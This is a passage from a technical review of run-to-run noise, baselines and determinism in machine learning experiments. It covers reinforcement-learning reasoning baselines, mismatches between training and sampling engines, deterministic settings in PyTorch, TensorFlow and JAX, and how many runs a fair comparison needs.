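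On 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%), the first attempt passed in one version and failed in the other. With a second model, this happened on 104 of 820 tasks (12.7%). Both rates are far higher than the 1% to 2% of graded answers that changed for Rane, probably because an agent takes many steps and each result affects what it does next.

The two versions were not quite identical. Each project is a sequence of 20 tasks, and if the agent fails a task twice, the benchmark skips the rest and counts them as failures. Help on an early task can therefore let the agent reach later ones, so some of the 113 changes may be real effects of WatchPoint. The projects on which the researchers had switched the help off are a cleaner test because nothing had changed on them. On these projects, the share of tasks passed within two attempts still fell from 34.5% to 31.2%, and one project fell from 50% to zero.

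Yang and colleagues attribute the noise to differences in the agent's environment, where web servers start at different speeds, commands time out, and files are listed in a different order. They rule out random sampling by the model. However, they ran the models on other companies' servers, where batch sizes vary, so a lack of batch invariance may have contributed. They estimate that noise alone can produce differences of up to 6 points. WatchPoint's overall improvement was 1.5 points, so a single pair of runs cannot establish it.

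### Baselines in reinforcement learning for reasoning

Since early 2025, many papers have used reinforcement learning to improve language models' reasoning. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. The baseline is often the model as it was before this training, and the benchmark is often AIME'24, where each problem is worth 3.3 points.

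Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine such models 20 times each, changing only the seed that controls the random choice of tokens. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points in the scores. The higher figures are probably gaps between the best and worst runs, because a test of 30 independent problems cannot have a true standard deviation above 9.1 points. In their later tests, most values for AIME'24 were between 3 and 8 points.

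With random sampling, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 6.3 points on AIME'24, so averages of 16 runs should vary by about 1.6 points and averages of 64 runs by about 0.8. Yuan and colleagues compared such averages across batch sizes and GPU counts in BF16, and found variation of 1.7 points for 16 runs and 0.4 for 64. Changing the batch size and GPU count therefore affected the averages about as much as drawing new random answers would, or less, and averaging over more runs reduced this effect too.

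Hochlehnert and colleagues also ran the same model on five computer clusters and got average scores up to 8 points apart. Some of this difference is sampling noise. If the standard deviation between runs (σ) is 6 points, five averages of ten runs each will typically span more than 4 points by chance. The real effect of the hardware was therefore probably smaller than 8 points.

They then retested published models under one standard set-up. The table shows some of these models, all of which other groups trained from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with reinforcement learning. Each entry gives the average accuracy and standard deviation over ten runs for the two AIME sets and three runs for MATH500.

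| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 85.1 ± 0.8 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 | 84.1 ± 0.2 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 | 84.2 ± 1.1 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 87.9 ± 1.2 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |

The developers of the three Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but in the retest none of these models was significantly better than the starting model. DeepScaleR was the only model that Hochlehnert and colleagues judged clearly better across benchmarks. Its lead of 8.3 points on AIME'24 is about 3.2 standard errors. They suspect that FastCuRL's gain is specific to older benchmarks, but that may be too harsh, since its lead of 4.7 points on the newer AIME'25 is about 2.3 standard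 errors.

These standard errors measure only the variation in a model's answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls this prediction noise and separates it from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Ten runs on the same 30 problems don't measure how the models would do on 30 others. But when Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions, prediction noise was usually larger than data noise, so repeated runs remove much of the uncertainty.

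Reinforcement learning did produce clear gains from other starting points. On MATH500, the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.3%, and a version trained with a method called Oat-Zero scored 79.4%. But Qwen's instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%, so the new method can look like a large advance or a step backwards depending on the baseline.

Besides noise, gains can disappear because the starting model's reported score was too low. As the previous section mentioned, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found such scores in 2025 when they checked seven popular papers against the results of Qwen's developers. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than its starting model does when tested properly. Chandak and colleagues trace the low scores to test settings, such as the wrong prompt format, an unsuitable temperature, or a program that fails to recognise correct answers.

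Averaging more runs would not correct this misconfiguration. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that changing the temperature alone moved some scores by up to 15 points. Leaving out the prompt template lowered the scores of instruction-tuned models, and a tight limit on answer length cut off long solutions before the model reached an answer. Reinforcement learning can then appear to improve reasoning when it has only taught the model to use the expected format or finish within the limit. Better test settings would give the starting model much of the same gain without training.

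Selection may also have played a part, since Chandak and colleagues chose papers that had attracted attention online. An unluckily low baseline makes a gain look larger, and large gains attract attention. Rerunning the starting model several times with the paper's own settings would show whether the settings or bad luck lowered the baseline. If the average score stays low, the settings are the cause, and if it rises, the first run was unlucky.

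Some of the surprising claims may also be true only for certain models. Researchers had reported, for example, that training on a single problem works as well as training on a whole dataset, and that rewards need not be accurate. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes conflicting conclusions about such claims to differences in how well the model already suits the task. If so, two groups using different models could disagree even if both tested their baselines correctly.

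### When sampling and training engines disagree

Rounding can also change how well a reinforcement-learning baseline trains. For speed, most systems generate answers with a sampling engine such as vLLM and compute the gradient with a separate training engine. Both engines use the same weights, but their kernels add numbers in different orders, so they give each token slightly different probabilities.

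The difference between the training and sampling engines matters because the standard gradient formula assumes that the answers come from the model being trained. The formula averages R(y) × ∇log π(y) over answers drawn from π, where R(y) is the reward for answer y and π(y) is the probability the training engine gives it. But the system draws its answers from the sampling engine, which gives y a different probability, μ(y). This biases the gradient, and more samples will not remove the bias. Weighting each answer by π(y)/μ(y), a method called importance sampling, corrects it.

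These weights can become extreme for long answers, because the ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the engines' log-probabilities typically differ by 0.01 per token and the differences are independent, the log of the ratio for 10,000 tokens has a standard deviation of 1. Many answers would then have weights above 2.7 or below 0.37. Common fixes cap the weights or discard answers whose weights are too high.

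Thinking Machines tested the effect by training an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems in three ways. Without any correction, the reward collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly with importance weights, and also without them when the researchers made the two engines agree bit for bit. Removing the mismatch and correcting for it both prevented the collapse, so the mismatch was very probably the cause, although the researchers describe only one run of each kind.

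Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, attribute the mismatch to BF16's coarse rounding and propose a much simpler remedy: switching both the training and inference engines to FP16. The gap between 1 and the next larger number is 0.00098 in FP16, compared with 0.0078 in BF16. But FP16 covers a smaller range of numbers, so very small gradients can round to zero. The usual solution is to multiply the loss by a large factor before the backward pass and divide the gradients by it afterwards, which common training libraries do automatically.

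With FP16, the two engines' probabilities agreed much more closely. Models trained more stably, learned faster and reached higher rewards across several algorithms, several model families and two software frameworks. The improvement seems to have come from better training, because the starting model performed about equally well in each format. Before training, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B scored 29.9% on AIME'24 in BF16, 30.9% in FP16 and 28.4% in FP32.

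Qi and colleagues conclude that FP16 makes the specialised fixes unnecessary. They also object that the fixes require an extra calculation, which they estimate adds about 25% to the computation needed for training, and that the finished model is still tuned to the training engine although people will use it with the sampling engine. The simple algorithm they return to still includes an importance weight, so they have dropped only the more elaborate versions of the correction.

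If a baseline collapses in BF16 but not in FP16, the advantage of some published algorithms may come from the baseline's number format. A method that caps extreme weights could easily beat the BF16 baseline but have little or no advantage over the same baseline in FP16. A fair test would run both methods in both formats.

A model's answers can vary even when its training is stable. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, the two reasoning models' scores on AIME'24 still had standard deviations of about 6 points in FP16, so a baseline with stable training needs repeated scoring like any other.

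## Can a baseline be made deterministic, and is that enough?

A researcher can usually make a baseline give the same score every time if she keeps the software and the type of GPU the same. This slows training, sometimes by a few percent and sometimes by a factor of two or more. Determinism helps her find bugs and lets other people check a run exactly. It helps much less when comparing two methods, because the repeatable score is only one of many the baseline could have produced.

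### The settings, in order

These steps are for PyTorch on an NVIDIA GPU.

1. Seed every random number generator. `torch.manual_seed(0)` covers PyTorch on both the CPU and the GPU. Python's `random` module and NumPy need their own calls, and so does any separate NumPy Generator object. Set `PYTHONHASHSEED` before starting Python. This step fixes the initial weights, the shuffling and dropout.
2. Seed the data workers. PyTorch's documentation gives a short function that derives each worker's NumPy and Python seeds from its PyTorch seed. Pass it to DataLoader as `worker_init_fn`, together with a seeded `generator`. This fixes the random crops and flips, provided that the number of workers also stays the same.
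3. Set `torch.backends.cudnn.benchmark = False`. cuDNN then stops timing its convolution algorithms and picks the same one in every run.
4. Set the environment variable `CUBLAS_WORKSPACE_CONFIG` to `:4096:8` before the program starts. This gives cuBLAS scratch memory of a fixed size, so it no longer switches to another implementation when several streams run at once.
5. Call `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)`. PyTorch then replaces non-deterministic operations where it can and raises an error where it can't. The call also stops PyTorch's compiler from timing kernels, and it fills new memory with a known value in case the program reads it too early.
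6. Keep the library versions, the driver, the type of GPU and the number of GPUs the same.

Alliance Doc's *AI and Machine Learning*, a guide for users of Canadian research computers, explains the format of the value in step 4: `:16:8` means eight buffers of 16 KB each. `:4096:8` therefore means eight buffers of 4 MB each. NVIDIA uses this value in its vision toolkit.

In TensorFlow, steps 1 to 5 take only two calls, both of which Okoe-Mensah's program apparently lacked. The first sets the Python, NumPy and TensorFlow seeds together. The second makes TensorFlow's operations and the tf.data pipeline deterministic. According to the documentation page *tf.config.experimental.enable_op_determinism*, once determinism is enabled, TensorFlow's own random operations raise an error if the user has not set a seed, but Python's and NumPy's do not.

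JAX, a third library, compiles programs with XLA. One XLA flag bans non-deterministic operations and turns off the timing of kernels that XLA uses to choose between them. A user who only wants to stop XLA from choosing different kernels in each run can save its choices once and reuse them in later runs. This keeps the fast kernels, but the results of atomic additions can still vary.

| | PyTorch | TensorFlow | JAX |
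|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | One call each for PyTorch, Python and NumPy | `tf.keras.utils.set_random_seed(1)` | A key passed to each random function, plus Python's and NumPy's seeds |
| Deterministic operations | `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)` | `tf.config.experimental.enable_op_determinism()` | `--xla_gpu_exclude_nondeterministic_ops` |
| If no deterministic version exists | Error, or a warning if the user prefers | Error | Compilation fails |

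Step 6 is easy to neglect because nothing in the code enforces it. Bouthillier and colleagues saw results change with the GPU model and the PyTorch version, and had trouble when someone updated the CUDA drivers. They restricted each task to particular machines. A newer library version can also help. In their paper on *mlf-core*, a framework for deterministic machine learning, Heumos, Ehmele and colleagues (2021) tested the decision-tree library XGBoost. Version 1.1.0 was repeatable on one GPU when compiled with CUDA 10, but not with CUDA 9.

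Training on several GPUs may need further settings. In its 2019 slides, NVIDIA reported that its recipe for one GPU also worked on two but failed on more than two until the engineers turned off a feature that combined gradients as they became ready. With only two GPUs, the order in which their gradients are added can't matter. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* describes a single switch for AMD GPUs that makes them exchange gradients in a fixed ring and forbids atomic additions in matrix multiplication. AMD adds that the system must also divide the model among the GPUs the same way in every run.

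### How to test whether it worked

Deterministic mode cannot detect nondeterminism inside custom kernels, and according to TensorFlow's documentation, bugs may let some operations vary without raising an error. The settings therefore need to be tested, and comparing final scores is a poor way to do it. NVIDIA trained a small model five times on a GPU without any fixes for nondeterminism. The sum of the weights was different each time, but three of the five runs had the same final loss to the last printed digit.

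A hash of the weights is a more sensitive check. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any amount of data into a short string, and changing a single bit gives a completely different string. A researcher can run the training script twice, printing a hash of each batch of data and a hash of all the weights before training and after steps 1, 10 and 100. The first hash that differs between the two runs points to the cause.

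| First mismatch | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Weights before training | A missing seed for the initial weights |
| A batch of data | File order, a worker's seed or an unseeded augmentation |
| Weights after step 1 | An operation that varies nearly every time, or unseeded dropout |
| Weights after step 10 or 100 | An operation that varies only occasionally |

Two runs that match for a hundred steps can still differ later. NVIDIA's engineers found one difference that appeared about every ten steps, another about every hundred, and a third only every few thousand. The rarest disappeared when they updated the driver, and two of their earlier fixes then turned out to be unnecessary.

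To find the operation responsible, she repeats the first step that differs and hashes the output of each layer, then the gradients in the order the backward pass computes them. The first operation that gets identical inputs but gives different outputs is the source. Everything that depends on it will probably differ too, so later mismatches are of little use in finding the cause. In a large network she can start in the middle and halve the search range each time, which takes about ten checks for 1,000 operations. NVIDIA built a tool for TensorFlow that works on the same principle. It inserts probes at chosen places and, after two training runs, reports where and at which step they first differ.

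In *Towards Training Reproducible Deep Learning Models*, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2022) trained a model twice. If the two copies differed, they listed every library function the program had called and looked for any that were on NVIDIA's list of non-deterministic functions. For the digit classifier LeNet-5, they found the function that adds a constant to each layer's output. They replaced it and trained twice again, and the copies matched. The method made all six of their public image classifiers repeatable. A seventh model, which Huawei uses to forecast energy consumption, still varied after the standard fixes because of a function that sums values in groups. An experimental patch fixed this.

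Long jobs also need to be tested for whether they give the same result after being stopped and resumed, because a cluster may interrupt them. Bouthillier and colleagues ran each of five seeds five times, then ran each seed once more, stopping after every epoch and resuming later. These tests exposed many bugs. A resumed run matches an uninterrupted one only if the program has saved the state of its random number generators along with the weights.

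### When an operation has no deterministic version

If PyTorch stops with an error, the researcher can rewrite the operation, as NVIDIA's toolkit does for the attention kernel in Deformable DETR. A replacement that computes the same function changes only the rounding. Since a change in rounding acts like a new seed, the baseline's average score should stay the same.

Replacing a non-deterministic operation with one that computes something different changes the baseline. PyTorch lists the backward pass of bilinear interpolation among the operations that raise errors in deterministic mode, but not that of nearest-neighbour interpolation, which copies the closest pixel. Switching a segmentation network to nearest-neighbour interpolation avoids the error but makes the enlarged image blockier, and the network may be better or worse on average than the published one. A researcher who makes this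 switch should call the result a modified baseline and compare its average with the original's. Even an equivalent replacement can change the baseline indirectly. NVIDIA's version, for example, uses more memory, which could force the researcher to use a smaller batch.

Moving the operation to the CPU leaves the method unchanged, but it is slow because the data must travel between the GPU and the CPU. It also doesn't guarantee determinism. When NVIDIA trained its small test model entirely on a CPU, the sum of the weights ranged from −9.0 to −13.6 over five runs, a much wider range than on the GPU. The runs became identical when the engineers limited the program to one thread.

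If neither option is practical, `warn_only=True` makes PyTorch print a warning and continue. NVIDIA's toolkit does this by default so that existing training jobs still run. The paper should then name the non-deterministic operation and report how much noise remains. Bouthillier and colleagues could not make their image segmentation network fully repeatable, so they trained it 200 times with every seed fixed and reported the spread as numerical noise.

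### What determinism costs

How much determinism slows training depends mostly on which kernels a network uses, so figures from different studies vary widely. "Extra time" in the table is relative to ordinary training.

| What the study timed | GPU | Extra time | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model for self-driving cars | One NVIDIA GPU | About 6% | NVIDIA, 2019 |
| cuDNN's deterministic option | V100 | About 15% | Summers and Dinneen, 2021 |
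| Ten common image networks | P100, V100, T4 | 1% to 111% | Zhuang and colleagues, 2021 |
| Six public image classifiers | P100 | 24% to 114% | Chen and colleagues, 2022 |
| Small network with 7 × 7 filters | P100 | 646% | Zhuang and colleagues, 2021 |

Zhuang and colleagues describe the result in the last row as an overhead of up to 746%, a figure that is often quoted. They scale their results so that 100% means no slowdown, so deterministic training took about 7.5 times as long, not 8.5 times. This is an extreme case, from a six-layer test network with unusually large filters on the oldest of the three GPUs. The same network took 2.4 times as long on a V100 and about twice as long on a T4. Among the common networks, MobileNet slowed down by 1%, and VGG-19 by 85% on the V100. These figures cover only GPU computing time, so a job that often waits for data would slow down less.

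Chen and colleagues timed whole training runs. The model that was slowest to train, WideResNet-28-10, took 7.1 hours normally and 15.0 hours with deterministic operations. In the time one deterministic run takes, a researcher could train the model normally twice, with different seeds.

Some of the slowdown from making code deterministic is avoidable. According to TensorFlow's documentation, a data pipeline can become several orders of magnitude slower if its augmentations use ordinary random operations, because it then processes the examples one at a time. Operations that take their seed as an input, instead of drawing on a shared generator, can still run in parallel.

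Identical results on different GPUs are harder to get, but NVIDIA's CUB library can now produce them for one operation, summation. It can sort the numbers into three ranges by size and add them in a way that gives the same bits on any NVIDIA GPU. On an H200, NVIDIA found that this took 20% to 30% longer for large sums. CUB doesn't yet do the same for other operations, so it can't make a whole training run give identical results on different GPUs.

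### Identical answers from a language model

Deterministic inference can add much less overhead than deterministic training. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a service for cases such as trading bots and bet settlement, where people who don't trust each other rely on a language model's answer. Anyone can challenge an answer, and other computers then rerun the request. If their output differs by even one byte, the operator loses money, so honest operators need exact repeatability.

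Alves and colleagues tested a system whose kernels always add numbers in the same tree-shaped order and never use atomic additions on floating-point numbers. The system also fixes the seed for choosing tokens. They ran it on two machines with H100 GPUs, using 1,000 prompts for summarising, reasoning and programming, and hashed each run's prompt, the scores of the possible tokens and the tokens the model chose. All the hashes matched across 10,000 runs. If the runs were independent, the true mismatch rate is probably below 3 in 10,000.

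When the team compared an A100 with an H100, no hashes matched, even though the token scores differed by only about one part in ten million. The hashes included the scores, so any difference in the scores prevented a match. Many of the texts may have been the same, but the paper doesn't report how many. The service therefore compares answers only between GPUs of the same type. Early tests also found differences caused by faulty memory, which no software setting would fix, so the team turned on the GPU's error correction.

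The deterministic kernels ran matrix multiplication at 95% to 98% of the speed of cuBLAS, but this doesn't measure the speed of a whole server under load. Servers such as vLLM and SGLang also have deterministic modes. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) say in *Stochastic CHAOS* that these modes still cause noticeable slowdowns, but they don't give figures.

### What exact repetition is good for

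Determinism is most clearly useful for debugging. If training fails at step 40,000 because a number has become infinite, a deterministic program will fail at the same step when rerun, so the programmer can stop just before it and inspect the values.

Determinism also makes it easier to check that a rewrite changed nothing. Suppose a researcher tidies up the baseline's code and wants to be sure that she hasn't lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points. If σ is 0.22 points, she would need about 76 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting such a drop. If the program is deterministic, she can instead run each version for 100 steps and compare hashes. If they match, the rewrite has changed nothing in those steps. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because a harmless change to the order of a sum also changes the bits.

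Developers of a reference implementation could help their users in the same way by publishing a hash of the weights after 100 steps, along with the GPU type and library versions. Users could then check their set-up within minutes, before training for days.

Determinism is also necessary for measuring one source of noise at a time, as Summers and Dinneen did.

### Does it help to give both methods the same seed?

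Researchers sometimes run both methods with the same seed, in the hope that any luck in the seed will cancel. With equal σ for both methods, the variance of the difference between two single runs is

Var(D) = 2σ²(1 − ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the two methods' scores when they share a seed. If ρ were 0.9, sharing the seed would be worth as much as running each method ten times. If ρ is zero, it achieves nothing.

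Summers and Dinneen did not compare two methods with matched seeds, but their results suggest that ρ, the correlation between two methods' accuracies when they share seeds, is small. The most favourable case is when both "methods" are the same network and differ only through cuDNN noise. If the seeds had a large and lasting effect on accuracy, fixing them would greatly reduce its standard deviation, but it fell only from 0.26 to 0.22 points. Assuming the fixed seeds were typical, ρ is about 1 − 0.22²/0.26², or 0.28, with a standard error of roughly 0.13. Sharing the seeds would then reduce the standard deviation of the difference in accuracy by only about 15%.

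The benefit of sharing seeds seems even smaller when we look at predictions on individual images. Two networks that shared every seed disagreed on nearly as many test images as two that shared none. Two different methods should have less in common than two runs of the same method, because their training paths diverge from the first step.

With the same seed, the baseline and the new method may still not use the same random numbers for the layers they share. PyTorch normally draws all initial weights from one global generator. If the new method has an extra layer near the start, that layer uses some of the numbers, and every later layer gets different initial weights from the baseline's.

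Matching does work when the shared choice has a lasting effect. In Summers and Dinneen's single-layer models, for example, a shared seed could cancel much of the noise. Sharing the training and test data is useful for deep networks too, since an easy test set is usually easy for both methods. Matching the remaining seeds does no harm, but a researcher shouldn't count on it to replace repeated runs.

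### Why more randomness gives a better estimate

Bouthillier and colleagues recommend changing as many sources of variation as possible in each run instead of fixing the seed. These include the initial weights, the data order, the augmentations, the split into training and test data and, if compute allows, the whole hyperparameter search. The added variation spreads out the individual scores but brings their average closer to the method's true average.

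Anything a researcher keeps fixed affects all her runs in the same way. Suppose she trains a baseline 100 times on one split of the data, and the test part happens to be easy. All 100 scores are then too high, and averaging them doesn't correct the error. If she draws a new split for each run, some will be easy and some hard, and the errors largely cancel in the average. If she compares two methods on the same split, the effect of its general difficulty cancels, but the split may still favor one method over the other.

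Let V be the variance of one run's score and r the average correlation between runs that comes from the fixed choices. The average of k runs then has the variance

V/k + ((k − 1)/k) × r × V.

The first part shrinks as k grows, but the second approaches rV. With r = 0.2, five runs give a variance of 0.36V and 50 runs give 0.22V. No number of runs would bring it below 0.2V, the variance from five independent runs. Her error bar, calculated from the spread between the runs, would not reflect this limit. Varying more sources of variation between runs lowers r.

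The effect was large in their experiments. They compared procedures that tune the hyperparameters once with an ideal procedure that repeats the hyperparameter search for every run. When they changed only the initial weights, as most papers do, 100 runs were at most about as informative as two ideal runs. When they changed only the data split, 100 runs were as informative as two to ten ideal runs, and when they changed everything except the hyperparameters, as two to 100, depending on the task. Each of these procedures took 21 hours for 100 runs, while the ideal one took 1,070 hours. The wide range shows that the advice doesn't always make a comparison reliable. Where the outcome of the search matters a lot, runs that share one set of hyperparameters stay correlated.

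A researcher who records each run's random seed can use a different seed for every run and still repeat any of them.

### Does deterministic inference hide something worth measuring?

Joshi and colleagues object to determinism in language models on broader grounds. They argue that a language model assigns probabilities to many possible answers, so a single fixed answer per prompt hides most of what the model would do. They report that tests that use one fixed answer underestimate both what models can do and how easily they fail when the prompt is reworded. Abilities that appear in larger models over several answers can seem to be missing from a single answer. Methods that take a vote among several sampled lines of reasoning also lose accuracy when every line is the same.

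The safety argument against testing only with greedy decoding is the most convincing. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a prompt 1% of the time under random sampling. Greedy decoding may never produce that answer, however often the tester repeats the prompt. With random sampling, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of producing it at least once, and 300 have a 95% chance.

But this objection applies to testing a model on one answer, which deterministic kernels don't require. EigenAI's users can still sample at random by changing the seed, and each answer remains repeatable. A tester could draw 300 answers with 300 recorded seeds, find the three dangerous ones, and reproduce them exactly for whoever has to fix the model. Joshi and colleagues accept that bitwise determinism is very useful for debugging, regression tests and some audits. They also want the variation in a model's answers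 to come from the model's uncertainty rather than from rounding, and batch-invariant kernels help with that.

### Which setting for which purpose?

For most comparisons, the researcher can leave deterministic mode off and use the time to run more seeds. GPU noise adds little to the total variation when the seeds already vary, and the mode doesn't seem to change average accuracy. On ImageNet, Zhuang and colleagues measured 76.61% with deterministic software and 76.58% without it, both with varied seeds. If the mode slows training by only a few percent, it makes sense to leave it on so that she can replay any run that looks odd.

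| Purpose | Seeds | Deterministic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a bug | One, fixed | On |
| Checking that a rewrite changed nothing | A few, each run with both versions | On |
| Letting others audit a run | The original seed, published | On, with the same type of GPU |
| Measuring one source of noise | Vary that source and fix the rest | On |
| Estimating or comparing average scores | Many, recorded, with shared data splits | Off, unless it is cheap |
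| Finding rare answers from a language model | Many, recorded | On if someone must reproduce them |

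## How should a comparison with a noisy baseline be run and reported?

To compare average scores, a researcher needs many runs with recorded seeds. She should decide which runs to make, how many to make and what counts as a gain before she sees the final scores, because seeing them can influence each choice.

### The protocol, step by step

1. Rerun the baseline on the same type of machine, with the same libraries and test code as the new method. A score copied from a paper may come from an older library, a different test set or a lucky run. If the reruns average well below the published score, look for the cause before going on, and report both figures if the cause stays unknown.
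2. Make an A/A comparison. Split the baseline runs into two groups, treat one group as the new method and put both through the full analysis. This measures σ and exposes faults in the analysis, since the true difference is zero.
3. Write down the plan: the score that counts, the smallest gain worth detecting, the number of runs and the statistical test. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, recorded a hash of such a plan before a reinforcement-learning study began, and the software would not continue if the plan changed.
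4. Tune both methods with the same number of trials, the same validation data and the same rule for choosing the winner. The rule for choosing a checkpoint should match too.
5. Run the chosen settings again with new seeds. The winning score of a search is too high on average, so it should not enter the final comparison. Reveron-Fonseca reserved three seeds for tuning and left them out of every evaluation.
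6. Report every run, including failures. When two of Reveron-Fonseca's runs stopped early, for a restart of the machine and a shortage of memory, the repeats used the same seeds. A repeat therefore could not replace an unlucky run with a luckier one.

These steps deal with noise and selection, but a researcher can follow them and still choose the wrong baseline. In Reveron-Fonseca's study, an agent with a memory beat a smaller network without one by 25 percentage points at finding a red ball in a small maze. The memory let the agent remember what it had seen, but it also let the agent keep track of time, and each attempt ended after 32 steps. A memoryless network of the same size as the agent's came within 3.3 points once it received the step number as an input, so remembering what the agent had seen seems to explain little of the original gap. Running more seeds for the original pair would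 have measured the 25-point gap more precisely but would not have shown its cause.

### What an A/A comparison can reveal

If the new method adds a component to the baseline, the researcher can also run the new code with that component switched off. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes a student team's entry in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. The team started each new component at zero strength, so that the altered network's first forward pass matched the baseline's bit for bit. Any difference in that pass had to come from a bug. Several altered versions did have bugs in their first drafts, which made it hard to tell whether an early difference in loss was real.

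A single A/A comparison can mislead, as *Phantom Gains* shows. The paper examines which problems a language model learns to solve when it trains on its own answers. One common measure takes the problems that the original model failed in all of its attempts, here 128 per problem, and counts how many the trained model solves at least once. As a control, the researchers tested the original model twice. The measure counted 7 of 25 competition problems (28%) as learned, although no training had taken place. The model had solved each of the seven only once, by luck. Requiring two correct answers instead of one reduced the count to zero, which seemed to fix the measure.

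The control's score of zero was also luck. Each version in the experiment began with a test of the untrained model, so the researchers already had eleven such tests, which they could compare in 110 ordered pairs. Over all the pairs, 5.8% of the problems still showed false learning by the stricter measure, and in the worst pair 13.6% did. One of the self-trained models scored 4.8%, which is no more than an untrained model gets, though it would look like a small gain against a control of zero.

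The researchers also checked how many control tests a study needs. Estimates from any four of the eleven tests ranged from 2.2% to 9.8%, and it took nine tests to stay within 2 percentage points of the estimate from all eleven. Nine is a rough figure, because any nine of the eleven tests share most of their data with the full set and will tend to agree with it. The 110 pairs are also not independent of one another.

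The researchers eventually dropped the threshold and tested each problem against all 1,408 attempts by the untrained model, correcting for the number of problems. To check this test, they left out each of the eleven control tests in turn and treated it as a trained model. None showed a false gain. Using the same test, they found gains on 36 of 60 problems for a model trained on a stronger model's answers, and on 19 for one trained on its own majority answers.

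This control measures only the noise in a model's answers, because the weights never change. Someone who compares two training methods has to retrain the baseline for an A/A comparison, which takes much more compute. *Phantom Gains* therefore recommends at least three training seeds in addition to the untrained control.

### How many runs does each method need?

The number of runs depends on the size of the noise and the size of the gain:

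n ≈ 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ²/Δ².

Here n is the number of runs of each method, σ is the standard deviation between runs, and Δ is the smallest true gain the researcher wants to detect. The terms z₁ and z₂ set the risks of error. z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a gain of size Δ.

The formula follows from the standard deviation of the difference between two averages, σ√(2/n). The test detects a gain if the observed difference exceeds z₁ of these standard deviations. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true gain Δ must be z₂ standard deviations above this threshold. So Δ = (z₁ + z₂)σ√(2/n), and solving for n gives the formula.

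With σ = 0.22 points, the numerator is 2 × 2.80² × 0.22², or about 0.76. Detecting a gain of 0.3 points therefore takes 0.76/0.09, or about 9 runs of each method, and detecting 0.1 points takes 0.76/0.01, or about 76. Summers and Dinneen measured this σ with every seed fixed. When they varied all sources of randomness, as a researcher should here, σ was 0.26, which raises the required runs of each method to 12 and 107.

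The formula assumes that the runs are independent, both methods have the same σ, their averages are roughly normal, and σ is known. If the methods have different spreads, σ_N² + σ_B² replaces 2σ². A t-test, which estimates σ from the runs, needs about one more run, 10 instead of 9. The result applies only to the hyperparameters and test set she used.

If both methods share seeds, Reveron-Fonseca uses n = (z₁ + z₂)²V/Δ², where V is the variance of the difference between the two methods' results on the same seed. This matches the first formula when sharing seeds doesn't reduce that variance, since V is then 2σ².

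The choice of score can matter more than the choice of formula. Reveron-Fonseca trained two agents with 30 seeds each and retested every run three times to separate training noise from test noise. About ten pairs of runs were enough to detect a 10-point gap in the final success rate. Many papers instead report whether an agent "acquired" the task, meaning its score passed a set level. Test noise made up 76% of the variance of this yes-or-no result, and detecting the same gap with it would have taken about a hundred pairs.

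### When σ comes from a few runs

The required number of runs grows with the square of σ, so an error in σ changes it considerably. Suppose the A/A comparison has five runs and gives σ = 0.22 points. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true σ is 0.13 to 0.63 points. Detecting a 0.3-point gain could therefore take from 4 to 70 runs.

A cautious researcher plans with an upper confidence limit for σ rather than the estimate itself. The 80% upper limit is 1.56 times the estimate after a five-run pilot and 1.29 times the estimate after a ten-run pilot. Using this limit raises the planned number of runs of each method from 9 to 21 after the five-run pilot, or to 15 after the ten-run pilot.

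Jordan's results allow σ to be estimated for a well-trained image classifier from only two runs, using the share of test images that exactly one of them gets right. Two runs are enough because the estimate draws on thousands of images. But this only works where the test set causes most of the spread, so it would badly underestimate the noise in reinforcement learning.

A researcher can add runs if σ turns out larger than planned, but not because the gain has just missed significance. If she tests after each of five equal batches and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, a method with no real gain has about a 14% chance of appearing significant instead of 5%.

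### How often would one run beat another?

A significant gain may still be too small to matter. Bouthillier and colleagues therefore judge a new method A by the probability that one run of it beats one run of the baseline B, with a threshold of 0.75. If both methods have normal noise with the same σ, this probability is

P(A > B) = Φ(Δ/(√2 × σ)),

where Φ(z) is again the probability that a standard normal draw falls below z. The table uses σ = 0.22 points.

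| True gain (points) | Runs of each method for 80% power | Chance that one run of A beats one of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 76 | 0.63 |
| 0.2 | 19 | 0.74 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.95 |

The threshold corresponds to a gain of about 0.21 points, so a gain of 0.3 points passes and a gain of 0.1 does not.

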